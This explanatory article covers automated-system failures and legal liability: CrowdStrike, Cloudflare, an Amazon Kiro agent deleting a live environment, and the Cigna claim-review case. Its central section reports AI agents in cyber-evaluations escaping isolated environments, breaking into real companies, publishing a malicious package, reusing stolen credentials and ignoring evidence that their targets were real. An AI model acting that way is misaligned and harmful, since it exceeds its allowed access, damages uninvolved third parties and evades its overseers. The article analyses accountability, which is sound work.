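At 99% precision the company would wrongly isolate about one machine every 11 days. To do this and still catch nine attacks, the software could flag only about one in 11 million harmless events. A more realistic way to reach such precision is to act only when several signs point to an attack, as at QNET, where two separate detection engines raised alerts in the same second. That leaves the less obvious attacks to analysts. Microsoft's 99% doesn't measure how many attacks fall below the threshold, and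 the break-even figure excludes them.

The example also assumes that mistakes happen separately and cause similar amounts of harm. That assumption fails for a faulty release, which can affect every machine at once.

### CrowdStrike: a missing input

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can catch malicious programs as the computer starts. An error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas one in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

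CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch in the number of inputs for a type of detection rule. CrowdStrike regularly sends its Falcon software small files of detection rules written by its engineers. In February 2024 it introduced a new type of rule to detect attackers who abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20.

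This did no harm for months because every rule of the new type accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never tried to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value for that input. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it was not allowed to use and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike missed several chances to find the mismatch. Its 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for the 21st input. It had tested the first rule of this type under heavy load, but did not test every later rule this way. An automated checker called the Content Validator compared each new rule with the definition. Because the checker used the definition as its standard, it could not detect that the definition itself was wrong, and it passed the faulty rule for matching the 21 inputs listed there.

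CrowdStrike then sent the file to its customers without trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

Falcon contains AI models, but CrowdStrike says the faulty rules were separate from them. People wrote the rules, and conventional software checked and distributed them. Installation was still fully automated on the customer's side, since nobody at an affected airline or hospital decided whether the rules should go onto its computers.

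### Cloudflare: a file that was too long

Cloudflare's outage involved machine learning, although the model itself did not malfunction. The company uses the model to score how likely each request to a customer's website is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests with poor scores. The model relies on a file that lists the traits it examines. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network because attackers change their methods quickly.

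According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed a database's permissions on 18 November. A query that built the file then began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it allowed no more than 200. When the new file exceeded that limit, the software crashed instead of ignoring the file. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

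| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers changed the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Visitors to customers' websites began to see errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detected a problem |
| 13:37 | Engineers were confident that the bot file was the trigger and worked on restoring an old one |
| 14:24 | They stopped the automatic creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A working file was in place worldwide, and most traffic recovered |
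| 17:06 | All services had recovered |

Cloudflare detected the problem in three minutes but took about two hours to diagnose it. It was introducing the database change gradually, which is normally a sensible precaution, but here some rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one, and each went to the entire network. Service recovered and failed again every few minutes, which looked to the engineers like an attack. Cloudflare's status page happened to go down at the same time, which strengthened that suspicion.

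Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so a website that blocked suspected bots would also have turned away many real people. Customers were supposed to be on the loop, able to intervene, but most who weren't already logged in could not get into Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because the login page depended on another service that had failed.

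### Who has paid for the CrowdStrike outage

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike update and puts its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower version of its fraud claim. She noted Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Delta still has to prove them.

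In its trespass claim, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed the update on Delta's computers without its knowledge or consent, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If the claim succeeds, a supplier that updates customers' machines automatically will need to show exactly what each customer agreed to.

The size of any damages could depend on the negligence claim. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the company to win or, at worst, to pay damages in the "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2% of Delta's estimated loss. Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta has a strong reason to argue that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent in failing to test and stage the release. CrowdStrike's own analysis supports part of that argument, because one of its six findings is the lack of a staged release. In its report for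 the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said that the two sides were still exchanging evidence and that it could not estimate its possible losses.

Other claimants have had less success. A Texas federal court dismissed a class action by airline passengers in June 2025 and one by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. The shareholders did not appeal, and the passengers' appeal was pending in March 2026.

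CrowdStrike's expenses from the incident came to about $196 million by the end of April 2026, after insurance. It also gave customers discounts and extra services. Insurers have covered some of the customers' losses too. United Airlines is suing one insurer, Homesite, for refusing to pay a $5 million share of its claim, and says all the other insurers on the policy paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

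The US government also investigated Delta over the disruption to its passengers, although a supplier had caused the computer crash. It has since closed the investigation, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

### Amazon's Kiro: an agent's error or a user's

A December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, comes closer to an AI choosing to take down a service. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder reports that the Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter.

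Amazon blames "user error", not AI. It says a misconfigured role, the set of permissions a tool works under, caused the problem, and that the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, failed, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

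These accounts conflict less than Amazon's denial suggests. Excessive permissions explain how a tool could delete the environment, but not why it did, and Amazon's statement doesn't discuss Kiro's decision. An engineer with the same permissions might have repaired the system without deleting it. But Amazon is right that permissions matter whatever the tool, because restricting them can prevent an agent from deleting a live system by mistake.

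Since then, Amazon has required a colleague to review access to live systems. A second person therefore checks the access before the agent starts work, but nobody may review each deletion unless the reviewer also limits what the agent can do once it has access.

Kiro is a coding tool, not a security product. But security software needs broad permissions to isolate machines and disable accounts, so an agent that chose the wrong containment action could interrupt far more than a cost report.

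### Limiting the damage from a mistake

CrowdStrike now tests each new file on a small group of machines, then releases it to successively larger groups, checking the results at each stage. If the first group had contained 0.1% of the computers that crashed in July 2024, the faulty rule would have disabled about 8,500 instead of 8.5 million.

Staging delays protection for the later groups. The delay can be short for errors like CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers almost at once, but an increase in false positives may take hours or days to notice. CrowdStrike also lets customers choose when and where to install new rules, so a hospital could wait until others have used a rule safely, as long as enough customers are willing to go first.

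Cloudflare's case shows that a company has to roll out every change to its machines in stages, including files that software generates. Cloudflare now plans to check its own files as strictly as it checks data from users, and to add switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network. It could also have the software keep the last working file whenever a new one fails a check. On 18 November, that would probably have prevented the outage, though the bot detector would have been slightly out of date.

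Containment software needs a limit on how many actions it can take before a person reviews them. If it normally isolates nine machines a day, making it stop and call an analyst after ten isolations in an hour will rarely interfere with its work, but will prevent a faulty rule from disconnecting the whole company. A fast-spreading attack would also reach the limit, so the analyst must be on duty and able to lift it. The limit should also depend on the action. Defender restricted 700 devices at once at the educational institution, which was tolerable because the restriction paused only new policies and left the devices connected.

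Rollback has to work on a machine that is already failing. Cloudflare recovered most of its traffic within six minutes of stopping the faulty files, because it could still reach its own servers. CrowdStrike couldn't reach many of the computers it had crashed. A security program could avoid this problem by detecting repeated crashes at start-up and automatically returning to the previous rules. People also need a way to intervene that doesn't depend on the failing system. Cloudflare's customers lacked one when they couldn't log in.

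Defender lifts an isolation automatically after a set time, and staff can lift it sooner or exempt particular services from it. This keeps a false alarm from blocking someone all weekend. But if the alarm was real and nobody has cleaned the machine before the isolation ends, the attacker gets the connection back.

### Who answers for a wrong block

Patel and Weinbaum warn that responsibility becomes diffuse when an organisation automates security decisions without deciding who is accountable for them. A company can settle much of this in advance by dividing the decision into parts. Suppose security software wrongly isolates a computer in a hospital pharmacy at 3 am on a Saturday, and the pharmacist can't see any prescriptions for two hours.

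| Question after the incident | Who should be able to answer |
|---|---|
| Why could the software isolate this computer without approval? | The chief information security officer, who allowed it |
| Why did the list of exceptions omit the computer? | The head of the pharmacy, who knows what it does, and the security chief, who keeps the list |
| Why did it take two hours to reconnect it? | The manager responsible for the night shift |
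| Why did the software mistake normal activity for an attack? | The supplier |

The security chief is mainly responsible inside the hospital because they chose which actions the software may take by itself. This is fair only if the chief also has the power to change the settings, pay for a night shift and refuse a product that can't reverse its own actions. If the finance director rejected the night shift, they should answer for the two hours. The EU's NIS2 directive places part of this responsibility on the management bodies of many essential organisations, which must approve and oversee cybersecurity measures and can be held liable for violations.

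The best-known legal cases against security chiefs concern what they told others about security, not what they blocked. In 2022, a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of concealing a data breach from the authorities. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the security chief of the software company SolarWinds over statements about the company's defences, but it dropped the case in November 2025. These cases offer little guidance on what happens when a system is wrongly isolated in good faith.

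The hospital would have to defend the system as a whole, as a bank would after an automated freeze. Its defence would be stronger if the security chief had estimated the number and cost of wrong isolations before switching the feature on. If a patient is harmed, the hospital will probably face the claim first. It can then try to recover any damages it pays from the supplier, but the contract may limit what the supplier owes.

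## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a real company

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the systems of real companies during security tests. No employee chose the victims or approved the attacks, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the earliest one. Unlike a human hacker, an AI agent cannot be sued or prosecuted, so the victim has to find a person or company whose own conduct could make them liable.

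### What the agents did

To test whether a model could help criminals, developers ask it to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They switch off many of the safeguards that normally block such attacks to measure what the model can do. The test is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

AI agents broke into real companies during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic told its Claude models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. One model attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within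 about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. A third model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

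OpenAI's agents, which had no open connection, exploited software flaws to get out of an isolated environment. In July 2026 they spent several days inside the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had also used accounts at four other services.

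Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The partner was again Irregular, according to Meta's statement, quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google has since confirmed that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

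### What the developers took responsibility for

Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called them a "failure of operational security" but also blamed the models' behaviour. It added that the company's internal security was not involved.

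In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its first account. The account had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and further tests suggested that the models had disregarded good evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed the case of the malicious program and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

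OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the incident "should never have occurred" and that an internal team had seen in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The staff who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed.

Meta attributed its incident to Irregular's error and promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected such explanations and called misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

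None of these statements is an admission of legal liability. A company can take responsibility for repairing its test environment without agreeing to pay anyone. But a victim who sued could use the facts in the statements, especially OpenAI's account of the missed warnings.

### The UK taskforce's statement

Few disputes about harm caused by AI have reached the courts, so lawyers have to reason from older cases. The most detailed attempt in England comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. In July 2026 it published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a 130-page legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on how existing law applies to AI.

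The statement is not binding. Whittaker, who advised the drafters, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that judges may still follow it, since courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets. The statement covers only non-deliberate harm. It excludes data protection law, so it doesn't address whether customers can claim under that law if an agent copied their records. It also excludes public authorities' use of AI, so it doesn't apply to a scheme like Robodebt.

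Suppose a developer's agent breaks into the database of an English parcel company during a test, and English law applies. A contractor built the test environment and left it connected to the internet. The parcel company spends £200,000 investigating the intrusion and restoring its systems.

### The agent can't answer for itself

The taskforce starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so an agent can't own anything or appear in court. The parcel company therefore can't sue the agent, and the developer can't escape a claim by blaming it.

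Air Canada came close to that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

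The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, but an English court would probably reach the same result, because the taskforce says a company will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it held out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. The case was easier than a break-in case because Air Canada had chosen to speak to its customers through the chatbot, whereas no developer held out its agent to the parcel company, which had never heard of the test. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) describes the wider task as attributing liability to whoever developed, operated or deployed the system.

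### An employer answers for people, not for software

If a human employee of the developer had broken into the parcel company while doing their job, the developer might have had to pay even if its managers had done nothing wrong. This is *vicarious liability*, in which one party is liable for another's wrong. The taskforce concludes that it can't apply to an AI agent because only a person can commit the original wrong, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains.

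The developer can still be vicariously liable for its staff. If an engineer carelessly starts the test without checking the connection, the engineer has committed a wrong and the employer is liable for it. The parcel company therefore has to look for human carelessness before, during or after the agent's attack.

A company that replaces its human security testers with AI agents therefore escapes vicarious liability, one ground on which it could be liable without any fault of its own, even though the same work is being done. Some scholars would extend vicarious liability to machines for this reason. In the United States, *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes it as plausible that courts could extend the equivalent doctrine to AI agents that act on behalf of designers or users. The English taskforce sees no room for this under current law, so Parliament or a bold appeal court would have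 to make the change.

English law doesn't normally make a company vicariously liable for an independent contractor. That gives a developer a reason to emphasise its contractor's mistake, as Meta did, but this defence fails if the developer was careless too. Anthropic acknowledged that checks on both its side and its partner's could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. That acknowledgement would support a claim against either of them.

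### Whether somebody was negligent

The parcel company's main claim is negligence. The company has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer was careless, and that this carelessness caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The taskforce sees no conceptual reason why these rules can't apply to AI.

**Duty.** The parcel company is a stranger to the developer. Under English law, people often have no duty to protect strangers, but they are more likely to have one if they created the danger. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce applies this principle to AI. The firm lists developers' liability for creating a "source of danger" among the statement's more surprising findings. An agent told to attack computers, with its safeguards removed, fits that description well.

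The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Negligence law readily compensates injury and physical damage, but it rarely compensates a stranger for purely financial loss. If the agent had stopped a conveyor belt and injured a worker, the worker would have a fairly ordinary claim. The £200,000 the parcel company spent on investigators and new passwords is harder to recover, even if everyone agrees the developer was careless.

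To decide whether a developer was careless, a court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done at the time. In Anthropic's case, the connection was open, and someone could have found it by testing the environment from inside before the first run. OpenAI has a better argument about isolation, because it had tested its isolated environment and its agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Its position is weaker on monitoring. It did not run its usual monitoring on these tests, and it later found that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

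**Foreseeability.** The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so a developer's inability to predict this attack on this parcel company wouldn't by itself rule out liability. When a developer instructs an agent to break into a computer and the agent can reach the internet, it isn't hard to foresee that the agent may break into the wrong computer.

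A developer could argue more persuasively that it could not have foreseen an escape from a sealed environment, at least if the escape happened before July 2026. Each disclosure has weakened that argument. Lawyers told the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* that, in the United States too, more frequent incidents would make it easier to argue that a breach was foreseeable. The warnings OpenAI missed in May would be relevant to foreseeability as well as carelessness, because a company can foresee more when its own staff have already seen the first signs.

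The employee who supervised the test could also be personally negligent, for example by ignoring an alert. In practice, the parcel company would sue the employer, which has more money and is legally responsible for the employee's negligence anyway. The developer's internal rules would become evidence. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a very severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive. An employee who let an agent run for two hours after such an alert would have trouble justifying the delay.

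Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is closed, check that the task can be solved, tell the model which systems it may attack, and watch every run live. A court judging a 2027 break-in could treat these rules as evidence of what careful developers do. It should be more cautious about applying them to tests from early 2026, since a company doesn't admit it was careless by improving its safety after an accident.

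### Duties that a company can't hand over

Some organisations owe a *non-delegable duty*, which means they may let someone else do the work but remain liable if that person does it badly. Hospitals owe this duty to their patients, and employers owe their staff a safe system of work.

The taskforce's final statement extends this reasoning to AI. If a hospital uses an AI tool to treat a patient and the tool causes the harm that the hospital had to protect the patient from, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it chose and used the tool carefully. It can't defend itself by saying that the supplier's product was defective. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note that the hospital could seek a contribution from the developer. The patient is better off under this rule than under vicarious liability because they don't have to identify a careless employee.

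The doctrine would help the parcel company little, because the developer had not agreed to look after it. It also might not help a patient if a stranger's test agent broke into the hospital's records, because the hospital had not entrusted any part of the treatment to that agent. The doctrine fits the hospital's own software better, such as a security program that wrongly cuts off the pharmacy's computer.

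The parcel company might argue that the test was so dangerous that the developer is liable for what its contractor did. English courts recognise such a rule for exceptionally hazardous work but apply it very narrowly. Under a related American doctrine, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the foreseeable harm it causes, however careful they were. That doctrine might cover testing attack agents, but the developer would reply that such testing is safe in a properly closed environment.

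### Causation when several parties made mistakes

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's mistake. In the parcel company's case, the agent would have stayed inside the test if the contractor had closed the connection or the developer had checked it. Both mistakes therefore caused the break-in, although the contractor and the developer will each say that the other's was worse.

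The test can give the wrong answer when harm has several causes. Suppose the parcel company's server can handle 1,000 requests a second and test agents from three careless developers each send it 600. One agent alone would not crash the server, but any two would. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that the server would have crashed without its agent, because the other two were sending 1,200 requests a second. If the court accepted this from all three, nobody would be liable.

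English law can address this problem through an approach called *material contribution to damage*. If several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself, it may be enough that each contribution was material. Courts have used this approach in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why they could not use it for AI.

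AI's opacity is less of a problem in these break-ins than people often assume. Nobody may know why a model selected one target over another, but the developers kept transcripts of each step the agents took. To prove causation, the parcel company needs to show only that the agent entered its database and that the developer's carelessness let the agent out.

The parcel company's own mistakes could reduce its compensation. Anthropic's models got in partly through weak passwords and pages that required no login, while OpenAI's used publicly exposed credentials and flaws that Hugging Face could hardly have known about. Under the rule on contributory negligence, if a court held the parcel company 20% responsible because of a weak password, it would cut a £200,000 award to £160,000. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes a passage of the statement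 that says the reduction can't eliminate the claim.

### What contracts settle

The taskforce expects contracts to decide most disputes between the companies that build, supply and use an AI system. The developer and the contractor can agree in advance who must check the connection, who insures against a break-in and how much each can recover from the other. The fact that the contract concerns AI poses "no special difficulty".

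The parcel company signed none of these contracts, so they don't limit what it can claim, but they do affect who bears the loss in the end. If the contractor promised to supply an isolated environment, the developer might pay the parcel company and then recover the money from the contractor, up to any liability cap in their contract of, say, £50,000.

A business that uses an agent in its ordinary work is in a weaker position because it usually accepts the supplier's terms. If those terms exclude liability for what the agent does, the business may have to compensate anyone the agent harms without recovering the money from the supplier. English law restricts some unfair exclusions, but it protects businesses much less than consumers.

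### Why autonomy may move liability to the developer

A person who directs every step usually has the best chance to prevent harm. An employee who tells a program to delete a folder, for example, should have checked that it was the right one. When an agent receives only a goal and chooses the steps itself, its user has much less chance to foresee a mistake. But the developer decided how the agent behaves when it gets stuck and whether it stops at a boundary, and had the chance to test both.

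The taskforce therefore treats the level of autonomy, and the supervision that someone exercised or should have exercised, as central to liability. According to Pinsent Masons, developers become more likely to be liable as their systems do more without human input. But the statement names the deployer as well as the developer. A company that gives an agent access to its payment system and then leaves the agent unchecked for a week has also been careless, however autonomous the agent is.

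The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for unforeseeable uses, or for uses that somebody else should have tested, because the developer can't predict every use. The developer is also unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses the model, unless the model was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Someone who builds a narrow product, such as an agent that only processes invoices, has less excuse for not anticipating how customers will use it.

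This does little to help the developer in the security tests, because it built the model and was also, with its contractor, the deployer. It chose to test the model's ability to attack and had the safeguards removed. Nobody misused the agent. The harder disputes will come when a customer's agent breaks into another company while doing routine work, and the customer and developer each say the other should have stopped it.

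Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how a car drives while it is driving itself. The company behind the system is responsible instead. The think tank interface suggests drawing lessons from this for AI more generally. The rule suits cars because regulators authorise them and it is possible to establish exactly when the software was in control. There is no such clear line for an office agent that asks its user three questions and then works alone for an hour.

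### Why the crime of hacking fits badly

The break-ins look like crimes. Alston & Bird (2026) say that a human who knowingly used a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to Above the Law.

Hacking laws, however, depend on what a person knew or intended. The American statute generally applies to someone who intentionally or knowingly accesses a computer without authorisation. The basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. The developer's employees wanted the agent to attack a mock computer. The agent may have produced text identifying its target as real, but it is not a person who can commit a crime. Anthropic's finding that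 its models showed "recklessness" describes how software behaved, and a prosecutor can't use it in place of proof that an employee had a guilty state of mind.

The bank in the Shah case faced a similar problem, because its defence required somebody to have suspected money laundering. English courts can sometimes find the necessary link to a person's state of mind in how people designed a system, as the judge in Denmark's tax refund case accepted in principle. That would not help a prosecutor here, because nobody designed the tests to reach real companies.

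The statutes apply as usual when a person uses an agent on purpose. A criminal who sends an agent to rob a company is as guilty as one who uses any other program. In March 2026 a US federal judge relied on the same American statute to order Perplexity, an AI company, to stop letting its agent shop on Amazon for users. Perplexity had deliberately sent the agent there, so the dispute was about whether the access was authorised, not who had acted. An employee who sees that a test agent has entered a real system and leaves it running would be at much greater legal risk than one who never knew.

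Victims can also sue under the American statute, but they have to prove a violation first, which raises the same difficulty. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) treat a company's liability for its agent's acts as an open question. Mishcon de Reya identify a possible gap in British law and ask whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm to computers. Such an offence would cover a developer that ignored clear warnings, but it could also deter useful security tests if Parliament drafted it too broadly.

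### Is there a liability gap?

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that autonomous systems can cause harm that we can't fairly attribute to anyone. The taskforce largely rejects this for English civil law. It argues mainly that people still decide to build, test, connect and supervise an AI system, and that courts can judge those decisions. Ramakrishnan, who writes about American law, defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern developers of general-purpose models.

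The break-ins support the taskforce on this point. According to the published accounts, people could have done several things differently in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases, such as checking a connection or acting on a warning. It would be hard to say that no human was responsible for these harms. The taskforce's argument would be much weaker if an agent broke into a company after the agent's developer had taken every reasonable precaution. Nobody would have been negligent, and the victim would bear the loss.

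*Strict liability* covers such cases by making producers pay for defective products even if they were careful. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this liability for defective goods, but pure software probably doesn't count as goods. The Act therefore covers a faulty robot but probably not the same program running on a customer's laptop. The taskforce acknowledges this gap, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act.

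The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts this legislative approach with Britain's reliance on existing principles. However, the directive protects only individuals, and it doesn't cover property or data that they use exclusively for professional purposes.

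| Harm | English law now | EU law under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| A robot's faulty software injures a worker | Strict liability | Strict liability |
| A faulty health app injures its user | Probably only if someone was negligent | Strict liability |
| A faulty program destroys someone's family photos | Probably only if someone was negligent, and the loss may not qualify | Strict liability |
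| A test agent breaks into a company's database | Only if someone was negligent, and the loss may not qualify | Outside the directive, so national fault rules apply |

The four developers disclosed the kind of harm in the last row. A business in Hugging Face's position would gain nothing from the directive, even if it were based in Paris. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped such a business more. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was meant for claims based on fault, where victims of an AI system may struggle to gather evidence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

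Immunity can leave a victim without compensation even when it is clear who made the decision. In 2026 a US court held that judicial immunity, which also protects judges who issue warrants, covers a judge who had allegedly delegated a decision to AI. The losing party can appeal the decision but can't recover damages from the judge. Like the immunity that shields police officers after a false face match, judicial immunity protects officials whether or not AI is involved.

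Proof remains the taskforce's weakest point. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, welcomed the project but said that it "needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm", according to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026). A company that sues can ask an English court to order disclosure of the developer's transcripts, which in these cases would probably contain most of the evidence it needs. But it must first know it has a claim. Two of Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and told them. If a developer had not searched, or had kept no transcripts, they might have been unable to explain the intrusion or identify anyone to sue.

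## When human review helps and when it is a formality

In early 2022 the American health insurer Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. The letter, signed by one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, said the test was not medically necessary. ProPublica, which investigated Cigna's review system with The Capitol Forum, reported that this doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Over two months that year, Cigna's doctors together rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

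### A doctor's signature on every denial

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), applies fixed rules. It compares the code for a test with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that test necessary. It pays the claim if they match and sends it to a doctor if they don't. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

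Cigna (2023) disputes that account, describing PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments and involves no artificial intelligence or algorithm. It says that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the system checks claims after patients have been treated, and that it automatically pays 94% of them. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with another code. Cigna also says its medical directors review every mismatch individually, in groups of no more than 50 (Becker's, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*). But a limit of 50 per group is also consistent with the former doctor's account, and it doesn't show that anyone opened a patient's file.

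Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors operated the automated system. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's wording could not be read to let an algorithm decide while a medical director merely "pushes the button". California law also allows only a physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and Drozd wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so Cigna can still prove that its doctors did more.

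Part of the case failed. Three of the patients, including the lead plaintiff, could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna submitted a sworn statement that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that they had not received one. They had no evidence to the contrary. Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, according to Courthouse News. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) still denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That label may matter less than Cigna's denial suggests, because the test under both the plan and the state law is whether a doctor made the decision.

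By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would give the California plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent a wider class, if the judge approved it. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

### What reviewers do with good and bad advice

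If Cigna's doctors had opened the files, they would have caught some errors and missed others. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call *automation bias*. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. The figure is correct, but the experiment is also some of the better evidence in favour of human review.

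In that experiment, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*). Each clinician read all the scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without. The figure below for the AI alone is calculated from the published breakdown of the results.

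| Who made the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 87.2% |
| AI alone | 90.9% |
| Clinicians with the AI's diagnosis | 96.4% |

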